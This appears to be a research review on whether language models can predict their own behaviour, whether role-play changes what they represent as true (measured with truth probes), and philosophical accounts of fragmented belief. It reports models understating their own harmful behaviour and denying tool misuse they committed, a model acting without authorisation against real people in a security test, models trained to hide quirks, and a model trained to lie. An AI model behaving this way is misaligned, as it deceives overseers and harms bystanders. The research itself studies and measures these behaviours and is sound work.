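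| What the model was given | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Its own record under other conditions | +0.19 | – | – |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Predictions improved when models had more information, but not when the question was about the model itself rather than AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. Models might still have used self-knowledge to answer the generic question, by imagining what they would do themselves. To make this less likely, the researchers rewrote the prompts so that "you" did not appear before the final question. The accuracy of answers about "you" and about AI agents then differed by at most 0.01.

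The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-prediction than it looks, because averaging several models' answers cancels out random errors. A fairer test compares one model's answers with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The correlations were +0.27 and +0.25 respectively, so the answers fit the model's own behaviour hardly any better than they fit other models' behaviour.

A model's record also helped other models predict its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records and scored +0.28 at predicting each model's remaining results, while the models themselves scored +0.19. Claude may be better at this sort of forecasting, so the researchers also had six of the models read each other's records. These six scored +0.24 when predicting their own results and +0.25 when predicting the others'.

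The best predictor in the study, at +0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models. Self-knowledge doesn't have to beat this figure to be real, but the figure does show how much of a model's behaviour is shared. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share that is specific to a model as

1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, for example, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model.

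This share was about 4% for exam accuracy, so a model had almost nothing about itself to know. It was about 97% for breaking the airline's policy, but that test had only seven conditions, too few to measure a correlation well. The evidence against self-knowledge is therefore weaker than the number of evaluations suggests. Answers based on the exact items still added a little predictive value (+0.12) after the researchers allowed for what the other models' behaviour predicted, mainly on demographic bias and sycophancy. This could reflect self-knowledge or a good reading of the questions.

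The same controls would be useful for the studies in which stated preferences predicted advice or stated probabilities predicted decisions. Those results help someone who only wants to forecast what a model will do, but they don't show that the model has information about itself that an observer couldn't get by asking a different model.

### What the word "you" changes

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models made more favourable predictions for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, their figures for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they were given the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, their figures for themselves were higher. Blandfort and Pawar ran this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main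 findings.

A model's answer about itself can be more flattering than its answer about AI agents in general and also more accurate. One test tempted models to cheat for a higher score. When given only a description of that test, they understated their own cheating by 2 points on average but overstated that of AI agents in general by 31. Across all the evaluations, though, their answers about themselves were too low by 19 points and those about AI agents in general by 7.

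A model may also treat "Would you lie under pressure?" as a request for its principles and "How often would a typical AI assistant lie?" as a request for an estimate. In a side experiment with six models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed. Describing the misconduct explicitly could make the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted, on average, that it would cheat for points 75% of the time, but its average prediction fell to zero when the prompt explained that this meant picking a wrong answer because it scored more.

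So a model's claim that it would never do something carries very little information, even when it is true. In the test of tool misuse, every model flatly denied that it would misuse tools. The denial was correct for GPT-5.5, which never misused a tool in the conditions tested, but models that did misuse tools had given the same denial. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that anyone who can't measure a model's behaviour directly should ask about AI agents in general, or use measurements from a similar model.

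What a model says about a case can also differ from what it does when the case comes up during a task and appears real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied a security test in which a model had acted without authorisation against people unconnected to the test. They simulated the situation, added evidence that those people were real, and either let a model continue the task or asked it about the action. Six of the seven models often took the action in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The gap depended partly on the question, since only three models showed it clearly when asked just whether the person affected was real. Models that suspected a simulation might also have acted differently in a real case. The researchers also asked whether the action would do harm,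 not whether the model would take it, so the models may have lacked restraint more than self-knowledge.

### Larger models and training on a model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar found that frontier models' self-reports were not clearly better than smaller models'. On the four evaluations where they could compare the groups, the frontier models scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest gain is still possible. When reasoning improved a model's predictions from the exact items, it also improved the generic ones, which suggests that the model had become better at reading the questions.

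The researchers also measured how often each of four models answered "yes" to various families of questions, then trained each model to state its own rates. Afterwards, all four were better at predicting a related habit, their bias towards "yes", on kinds of question left out of the training. This bias is how much more often a model endorsed something when that required a "yes" than when it required a "no".

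But the training also changed the bias itself, by about 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B and 5 points in Gemma 4 31B. Suppose a model says "yes" 80% of the time and learns to report 80%. If the same training lowers its real rate to 60%, its report describes how it behaved before training. Another round of training with the new figure may shift the behaviour again. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training, and accurate reporting is easiest to teach to a model whose behaviour barely changes. What the models learned also didn't transfer consistently to the other evaluations.

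### Tendencies that training put there

The best evidence that models can know something about themselves comes from models that researchers have trained to have a particular tendency. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses two such experiments. In one, Betley and others trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In the other, Plunkett and others used only examples of choices to teach GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini how much weight to give each attribute of the options they chose between, as if teaching a buyer how much to care about price and size. The weights were randomly generated, and the models could report them accurately without looking back at their own decisions.

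Models could have produced Blandfort and Pawar's results by relying on a general theory of AI assistants, but no such theory includes weights that a researcher drew at random for one model. Reports of those weights must depend on what that model learned.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) provides less clear-cut evidence. Its models rated themselves as more harmful after further training had made them broadly harmful, and the ratings fell again after the researchers reversed the change. The models never saw examples of their own behaviour. However, the training might have taught them to speak as villains, in which case the self-ratings would be part of that role, since villains in fiction often say that they are villains.

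Models often need help to report what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model to have known quirks, then trained a small add-on that makes any of these copies describe its quirk. They tested the add-on on 56 other models, each with a hidden behaviour and further training not to confess it. With the add-on, 50 of them described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the add-on and 53% with the next best tool. In a related experiment, Qwen3 models without the add-on described their quirks less than 10% of the time, and larger ones did no better.

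### What would reconcile the results

The trained-in tendencies were recent, distinctive and easy to put into a phrase. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to describe how their ordinary behaviour varies across dozens of conditions, which is harder. Shenoy and colleagues found some sign that the age of a tendency matters. The model reported a behaviour 22 to 26% of the time when they trained it in after building the add-on, compared with 8 to 10% when the behaviour was already there while they built the add-on. They tested only two behaviours this way, both artificial, so it is unclear how well the method would reveal habits a model picked up in normal training.

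*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to a model is enough to produce this kind of self-description, and that the change is specific to one domain. A model could therefore report that it takes risks with money without having an overall picture of its behaviour.

Predicting one response also differs from predicting a rate. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its own next response to a single prompt, such as the second word. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while its self-reports on the behavioural evaluations hardly changed (from +0.18 to +0.19). They suggest that the calculation that produces a response already contains information about that response, which training can teach the model to report, but that no single calculation contains the model's rate across hundreds of situations.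 They did not look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

Even for single responses, the evidence that models have inside knowledge of their own behaviour is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help observers predict its behaviour better than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about how both models behave, and neither model learned to predict its own behaviour better than the other model did.

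To bring the two lines of research together, researchers could train one copy of a model to give in on law questions but hold firm on history, and a second copy to do the reverse, using only examples of the behaviour. They would then ask each copy, without any add-on, how often it would give in on each subject. If the copies relied only on general knowledge of AI assistants, they would give the same answers. If each copy's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than the other's, models would be able to report how often they behave a certain way under different conditions, and the poor results so far would reflect how faint or familiar their ordinary tendencies are. If both copies still answered 0%, the question itself would more likely be the obstacle, and rerunning the experiment with the add-on would show whether the knowledge was already there.

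## Does a role change what a model represents as true, or only what it says?

A model playing Darwin will say that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, as physicists of his day believed. Its words alone don't show whether it has stopped treating the claim as false or is only speaking in character. Asking it is unlikely to help, because it would probably answer in character too. Researchers have therefore measured models' internal activity during role-play, and found that a prompt or a little extra training usually changes what a model says about settled facts without much changing how it represents them. Heavier training can change both. On politically contested claims, and on the subject of a long conversation, a prompt alone can shift the internal readings, but it is less clear what those readings measure.

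### How a truth probe works

As a model processes text, each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 entries. To train a truth probe, researchers run many true and false statements through the model and record the list at one layer, usually for the last token of each statement. They then look for a weighted sum of the numbers that is high for true statements and low for false ones:

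*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

The *h*s are numbers from the model's activity, while the weights *w* and the constant *b* belong to the probe. Training the probe doesn't change the model. To apply the probe to a new statement, researchers run the statement through the model and calculate *s* from the resulting *h*s, without giving the probe the words.

Raw scores have no natural scale. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, therefore rescaled them so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1:

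calibrated score = (*s* − *m*₀) / (*m*₁ − *m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the average raw scores of false and true statements. If these averages are −2 and 3, a statement with a raw score of −1 has a calibrated score of 0.2. If the model then undergoes training that moves the raw score to −0.5, the calibrated score rises to 0.3.

### What else a probe could be measuring

A high probe score means that the model's activity resembles its activity on the true statements used to train the probe, but that resemblance may have little to do with truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that researchers must train probes on settled claims, and most settled truths are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe could have learned to detect any of these properties. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over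 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

The choice of layer explains some of these failures. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements at early layers label negated statements almost exactly backwards, while probes at middle layers handle them well. Other failures depend on the kind of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one type of truth in Llama 3.3 70B worked on several others but missed lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one.

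The main difficulty in studying role-play is telling the true answer from the answer the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates them with a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. With allies, the two answers are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either.

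Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time about a value, 0 or 1, stated in its prompt. Jayabahu then tested two probes that read the value from the model's activity during conversations with rivals. Each test paired a conversation where the value was 1 with one where it was 0, and a probe was right if it gave the 1 the higher score. The probe trained only on conversations with allies was right in 0.6% of pairs, while the probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals was right in every pair. A researcher with only the first probe might have concluded that the model no longer represented the true value, though its activity still contained it. The experiment doesn't show that the model believed anything, because the second probe may only have detected a copy of the value from the prompt.

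### Four standards for a belief

Accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly correct where the model should know the answer | "Paris is in France" gets a high score |
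| Coherence | Readings fit together logically and survive rewording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get similar scores |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | A probe trained on cities also works on plants |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Pushing "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain |

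Researchers can check accuracy and coherence within a single prompt, although rewording a question also tests coherence. Assigning the model a role mainly tests uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity across subjects, but the same reasoning applies to roles. If researchers need a new probe for every character, they can't read the model's beliefs when it plays a character they haven't studied.

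It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation. A model that says the aether exists while representing it as fictitious may still be using that representation, since a good liar also needs to know the truth. But the representation should affect what the model does, for example by making it back down when someone challenges the claim.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation. Some changes are appropriate because a prompt can contain real information. If a user says that a museum has moved, the model should revise its belief about the museum's location. But an instruction to speak as Darwin provides no evidence about light.

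### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether telling a model to play a role changes what it represents as true. They used 15 personas, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They compared these with other false claims on the same topics, which the person would have rejected. Both sets of claims are false, so a change that affects only the first set must be related to the persona.

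They used four methods to induce the historical personas: a detailed prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers placed in the conversation, light fine-tuning (further training) on 300 in-character answers, and a more intensive procedure called Open Character Training. That procedure trains the model to prefer replies that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. A fifth method induced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations.

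Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as its assigned character in every test after prompting and in 98% of tests after light fine-tuning. To test how committed it was, the researchers wrote a false claim as the model's own answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama after the three kinds of training.

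| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting and biographical examples also produced little change inside the model. They led the probe to score claims the persona would have believed somewhat higher than matched claims the persona would have rejected, but not within the range of true statements. After light fine-tuning, the claims the persona would have believed averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims from the same period. Subtracting the rise of 0.05 suggests that they scored about 0.38 before any role-play, well above an ordinary falsehood. They may have scored this high because they sound plausible, so the probe might be measuring plausibility.

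The defence rates support the view that lightly trained models are mostly acting. These models defended true claims from the period 65% of the time, so they did not give in to every challenge. But they often withdrew the period's false claims while staying in character, so a model playing Darwin could doubt the aether and still speak as Darwin.

Character training had a deeper effect. The trained models defended the character's errors, and they also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Emergent misalignment changed the probe scores most for claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators, and hardly changed them for neutral claims.

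The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The +0.28 covers only those two categories of historical claims, while the behavioural figures for emergent misalignment cover all thirteen. According to another part of the paper, the +0.12 for character training was measured at layer 30, where Sturgeon and colleagues' original probe did no better than chance on text in chat format. At layer 56, which they used for the other figures, claims the character would have believed rose by 0.20 relative to those it would have rejected. Character training may therefore have changed the model's representations more than the table suggests.

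Retraining the probe is another possible source of error. Fine-tuning can change how a model encodes truth, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. Jayabahu found that retraining can create apparent changes. With one prompt, a newly trained probe ranked only 8% of pairs correctly in conversations with rivals, compared with 98.6% for an old probe in the same conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements with the original probe. The shifts from emergent misalignment were as large as before or larger, and character training still raised the scores of the character's false beliefs. The original probe did not confirm that character training lowered the scores of modern truths, so the best evidence for that change is the model's behaviour.

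Probe scores also did not always match behaviour. Character training made Llama defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but it shifted probe scores less. For some categories of claim, emergent misalignment changed behaviour a great deal and probe scores very little. Among individual claims by the historical personas, the defence rate rose from about 7% for claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average to 27% for those one standard deviation above. The average correlation was only 0.21, so probe scores help predict which claims a model will defend but leave most of the variation unexplained.

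### When the readings flip

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes without any training. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and recorded its activity as it processed each possible answer. At first, a probe separated factual from non-factual answers well. When a user announced "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too.

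That result could be another case of a probe tracking the expected answer, so the researchers trained a better probe that included opposite-day conversations. They then replayed two conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and one in which a model talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but its scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. For example, it now scored "yes" as the more factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). This happened even though Gemma had not written the conversations.

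In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the scores switched depending on which side was speaking. A science fiction story written at the user's request had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the scores follow the role the model is playing and don't show a change in what it knows or believes. The debate supports this interpretation, since a real change of mind would be unlikely to reverse at every turn.

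Even a one-sentence prompt can change how a model represents political topics. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They then measured where 9,493 common words fell on two scales in the models' internal representations, one from liberal to conservative and one from bad to good. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two scales were unrelated without a persona (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75), and under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (0.79). The researchers also trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements without a persona. When the model was given a persona, the probes' ratings of disputed claims about subjects such as climate change and election integrity leaned towards that persona's politics.

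The subject matter may explain part of the difference from Sturgeon and colleagues' results. A model has learned from many texts that the aether doesn't exist, but its training texts contradict each other about politics and machine consciousness. The model's earlier statements may matter too. In the replayed conversations, the model appeared to have argued for the claims in question, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues' biographical examples only hinted at who the character was.

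Where researchers take the reading also matters. Kozlowski and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, where the activity is probably closely tied to what the model is about to say. When they averaged over all the tokens after the persona instruction, the way such contrasts lined up differed about half as much between personas. Sturgeon and colleagues read the end of a statement in the user's turn, before the model began to respond. But they report that placing the statements in the model's own turn did not significantly change their results, so position can't explain everything.

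Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion therefore holds reasonably well for settled facts but poorly for contested ones. A developer using a probe to detect a model's lies might miss a false claim that suits the model's current role.

### One preference signal, opposed characters

Unlike facts, preferences are supposed to vary from character to character. The internal pattern described earlier predicts which of two tasks a model will choose. Each character might have a separate pattern, or all of them might share one. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the Assistant's choices and applied it to other prompted personas, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the Assistant's.

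The probe helped to predict the evil persona's choices, and it predicted other personas' preferences better than assuming that they matched the Assistant's. If it had only learned what the Assistant likes, its scores should also have run opposite to the evil persona's preferences. This suggests that the probe picks up something closer to what the current character favours. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening the pattern changed the choices of every prompted persona tested. It also made the evil persona's writing more evil, but not the Assistant's.

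The transfer was imperfect, though, and worked better between some personas than others. The October 2026 version of the paper concludes only that "some preference information transfers" between personas. The researchers could not control choices in the same way in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. A probe trained on Qwen's Assistant also revealed almost nothing about a version of the model fine-tuned to be sadistic, so training may separate characters more than prompting does. Even in Gemma, where the evidence is more favourable, a shared representation doesn't mean the characters share values, because the same pattern can favour helping a user in one role and harming them in another.

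### Beliefs about oneself and about a character

A role can also include beliefs about the speaker. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each reaction from the point of view of a speaker with one of six beliefs: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They trained a separate version of each model for each belief, using about 340 reactions that almost never named the belief.

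The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire, written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each. On kinds of question the training had not covered, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief about one time in six before training and 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterward. The effect remained with an ordinary assistant prompt or no prompt, at 44% to 88% of its original size.

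The training also changed behaviour in unrelated tasks. Without an "I don't know" option, models trained to see themselves as incapable got about as many questions right as those trained to see themselves as capable. When the option was available, the "incapable" models chose it about three to six times as often on questions that both had answered correctly without it. The self-belief changed whether a model gave an answer, while its knowledge stayed about the same. Stating the belief in a prompt, without training, reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

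Calling this a belief still requires some caution. Only two of the researchers' predictions about behaviour held in every set of models they tested. The models also didn't express a belief more strongly in the situations it was about, whereas we'd expect a person who feels incapable at work but not among friends to express that belief more strongly at work. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the shift on the questionnaire seems to have come from a general tendency to give certain replies, whatever the situation.

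A model's beliefs about a character don't always guide how it plays that character. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied the trust game, in which a player decides how much of $10 to send to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and may return some of it. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age or openness affect people's trust, then had the models play 50 characters with those traits.

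The median rank correlation between the predicted and actual orderings was 0.80 for Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B. Explaining the game before asking for the predictions did not help, and the correlations for Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.40. These numbers are noisy. For a trait with only two values, such as whether someone is a US citizen, the correlation can only be 1 or −1.

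Adding the models' own predictions to the role-playing prompt raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered Gemma's from 0.40 to zero. When the models forecast how much a particular character would send over six rounds against a partner with a fixed strategy, their errors mostly grew as they looked further ahead. All three models are old and were not trained to reason at length before answering. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might do better. They measured what the models said about people, so their results don't show whether a truth probe would have predicted the characters' moves.

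### Do inner measurements need behaviour?

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers can't identify a belief by examining a model's activity in isolation. The paper draws on a distinction between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and plan the whole trial on that assumption without believing it. Acceptance depends on practical aims, so outside court the lawyer might not lend the client money. Belief responds to evidence and should remain much the same in court and at home.

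An accepted claim could satisfy all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to some degree, since it can affect behaviour, fit with other claims and apply across subjects. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are precise enough to distinguish acceptance from belief. They also worry that probes could miss fragmented belief, because a reading taken in one situation can't show that the model relies on different information in another. They propose starting instead with behaviour across many kinds of conversation, and only then looking for the mechanisms that explain it. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

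Probe researchers can reply that it makes sense to look inside a model when the behavioural evidence is poor, a reply Herrmann and Levinstein partly anticipate. We can find out what people believe by paying them for good forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Researchers can, however, inspect and change any number inside an open model, then restart the conversation from the same point. The criterion of use already requires an inner representation to affect what the model does, so good probe research also takes behaviour into account.

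The part of this reply about poor behavioural evidence has weakened since 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein could write that models did not plan over long periods. Models now carry out long tasks with tools, and we can often infer a good deal from their decisions about the probabilities behind them. The part about inner access has held up better. Someone who judged only by what a model says would conclude that a model prompted to play Darwin believes in the aether, and the probe gives an independent reason to doubt that. But Sturgeon and colleagues exposed the same weakness in the lightly trained models with a simple challenge, without looking inside them, and a probe alone would have understated how firmly the character-trained models held to their claims.

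Friedman and Duede accept that inner representations are worth studying, and their objection suggests a better way to do it. Researchers could keep the evidence for a claim fixed while changing the stakes. For example, the same character could discuss a historical remedy at a dinner party and then be asked to prescribe it to a patient. If the probe score and the advice both changed with the stakes, the model's attitude would look more like acceptance. If the score stayed low while the character praised the remedy at dinner and refused to prescribe it, the praise would look like acting. If the model represented the remedy as harmful at the bedside but not at the dinner party, it would be closer to what philosophers call a fragmented mind.

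## How can someone believe a thing for one purpose and not for another?

Philosophers developed the idea of a fragmented mind to explain people, who often know something in one situation and act in another as though they didn't. The best-known example is autobiographical. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), recalls three things he used to think about Princeton, where he taught:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
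- The railway near it runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Lewis uses "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees, so the three claims can't all be true. A street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south must be at least 50 degrees apart (90 − 20 − 20).

### How a contradiction spreads

Suppose that Lewis had held all three beliefs in a single belief state and had believed whatever followed from them. He could then have reasoned like this:

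1. The street and the railway are roughly parallel. (This is one of his beliefs.)
2. They are not roughly parallel. (This follows from his beliefs about their directions.)
3. Either they are roughly parallel or the Moon is hollow. (This follows from line 1, since "A or B" is true whenever A is.)
4. The Moon is hollow. (Line 2 rules out one half of line 3, which leaves the other.)

Any sentence could take the place of the one about the Moon, so Lewis would have believed everything. Logicians call this explosion. Some prevent it by rejecting the inference that leads to line 4. Lewis kept ordinary logic but denied that his premises were ever available together. He says his beliefs formed overlapping fragments that were active in different situations. One fragment contained the street's direction, another the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.

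| Claim | Fragment with the street's direction | Fragment with the railway's direction |
|---|---|---|
| The street runs roughly east–west | True | False |
| The railway runs roughly north–south | False | True |
| They are roughly parallel | True | True |
| All three claims together | False | False |

Lewis counted something as his belief if it was true according to at least one fragment. By that rule he believed each of the three claims but not all three together. He also didn't believe line 2, which is false according to both fragments, so the argument about the Moon fails at that line. Within a fragment, he could safely draw any conclusion that logic allows.

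The drawback is that someone can believe each of two things without believing both together. A stricter rule, which counted as believed only what is true according to every fragment, would avoid this. But it would leave Lewis with only the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, although he would have sincerely asserted all three claims.

### Believing everything that follows

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker gave a more general reason for dividing beliefs, which applies even to people who never contradict themselves. Philosophers often describe a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that the person has not ruled out. The person believes whatever is true in all of those worlds.

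In *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), Andy Egan describes a friend who was watching a film on TV when the power went out. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer, despite knowing that the power was out and that the computer wouldn't work without it.

Only four kinds of world matter here, because the power is either on or off and the computer either works or doesn't. The friend knows the power is off, which rules out the two kinds where it's on. The friend also knows the computer needs power, which rules out the kind where the power is off and the computer works. The computer doesn't work in any remaining world, so the friend must already have believed that it wouldn't, and the trip upstairs then makes no sense.

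The same reasoning wrongly implies that people believe every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, however hard it is to see, and all of mathematics, because a theorem is true in every possible world.

The puzzle goes away if the friend had two belief states, one containing the information that the power was out and the other that the computer needs power. Neither state alone rules out a working computer. Elga and Rayo report in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) that Stalnaker thought each of a person's actions could be rational because it depends on a coherent picture of the world, even if different actions depend on different pictures.

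*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* notes that fragmentation is only part of Stalnaker's explanation. Fragmentation explains why people fail to combine two beliefs, but not why they miss a conclusion that follows from a single belief, since that conclusion is true in whichever fragment contains the belief. It also can't explain why someone doubts a theorem, since theorems are true in all the worlds of every fragment. For theorems, Stalnaker suggested that the person lacks information about language. Someone who doubts the sentence "7 × 13 = 91" has not ruled out worlds in which those symbols mean something false.

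### One map or an atlas

Egan thinks fragmentation is worth taking seriously even for people with no interest in logic puzzles. His simplest case is Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. She hesitates and says she doesn't know when asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. Both answers depend on the same piece of information. High confidence, before she was asked, that the name was Gretl would explain her "yes" but not her hesitation, and low confidence would do the reverse.

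Egan objects that treating someone as having a single belief state that contains contradictions gets their behaviour wrong. He imagines how Lewis would have acted when asked which way was north. On Nassau Street, Lewis would have pointed at right angles to the street, and on the train he would have pointed along the track. In each place he would have behaved like someone with a perfectly consistent picture of the town, not like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible.

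The philosopher Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Egan prefers an image from Seth Yalcin, in which a person has an atlas and steers by different pages at different times. A theory of fragmented belief therefore has to specify both which pages are in the atlas and when the person uses each one. Someone who used Lewis's two maps the other way round, with the train map on the street and the street map on the train, would have the same atlas as Lewis but point in different directions.

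### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use what they call an access table to show how someone can believe a thing for one purpose and not for another. Each row gives a condition under which a person might call on information, and the information that is then available. They compare the difference between rows to the difference between two telephone directories, one sorted by name and the other by number. Both directories contain the same entries, but someone who wants to know whose number 545-3899 is can find out at once from the one sorted by number, and only after reading hundreds of pages of the one sorted by name.

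Their main example is the question of whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people can't think of one, although they have known the word "dreamt" since childhood. Here is an access table for such a person, with a third column for the resulting behaviour.

| Condition | Information available | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" | "Dreamt" is a word with the letters D-R-E-A-M-T | Says yes at once |
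| The person wants to use "dreamt" in an essay | The same | Spells it correctly |
| Someone asks for a word ending in "mt", and "dreamt" isn't in mind | Nothing relevant | Gets stuck |
| Someone asks for a word ending in "mt" just after mentioning "dreamt" | The same as in the top row | Gives the answer |

When the person who was stuck finally thinks of the answer, they don't seem to learn a new fact about English. Elga and Rayo say that information the person already had becomes available for a new purpose.

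In their later paper, Elga and Rayo put a set of probabilities in each row instead of plain facts. A person in a given condition should then choose the option with the highest expected value under that row's probabilities. Suppose a bet costs £4 and pays £10 if some English word ends in "mt". With "dreamt" in mind, a person is practically certain of winning and should expect a profit of about £6. Without it, the same person might put the chance at 10%, which makes the expected profit 0.1 × £10 − £4 = −£3. Refusing is then reasonable, even though the person already knows how to spell "dreamt".

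If we say that people don't believe a thing until they recall it, we still have to explain why they form some beliefs so easily. Elga and Rayo discuss this proposal in the case of Jack, who can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when he hears her name but can't name the person in 23-H when he hears the number. On this proposal, Jack has no belief about where she lives until he hears her name, but something in his mind must explain why he then forms one so easily. If the explanation is a memory, we still have to specify which questions bring it back, and an access table contains that information.

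The tables also record which information a person uses for which task, which a list of beliefs leaves out. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but who helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A list saying that the witness believes the culprit had a beard and also believes he didn't would apply equally to a witness who picked beardless men and described a bearded one, and the police would want to know which kind of witness they had.

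### How finely to divide

If a theorist can add a new row whenever a person does something surprising, an access table can fit any behaviour, so it explains none. Egan says limits are urgently needed. Elga and Rayo answer that the conditions should be fine enough to capture most of what the person does rationally, but broad enough to keep the table reasonably systematic. They don't require the rows to match separate stores in memory. This leaves room for judgment. "Asked for a word by its last letters" is a useful condition because it covers many puzzles, while "asked about 'mt' on a Tuesday" would need special justification.

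Two sets of beliefs can also guide a person at the same moment. Egan borrows Stalnaker's example of a strong chess player who gives terrible advice. He can play well at one board while sincerely misleading his friends at the next. The conditions in a table therefore have to distinguish tasks as well as situations.

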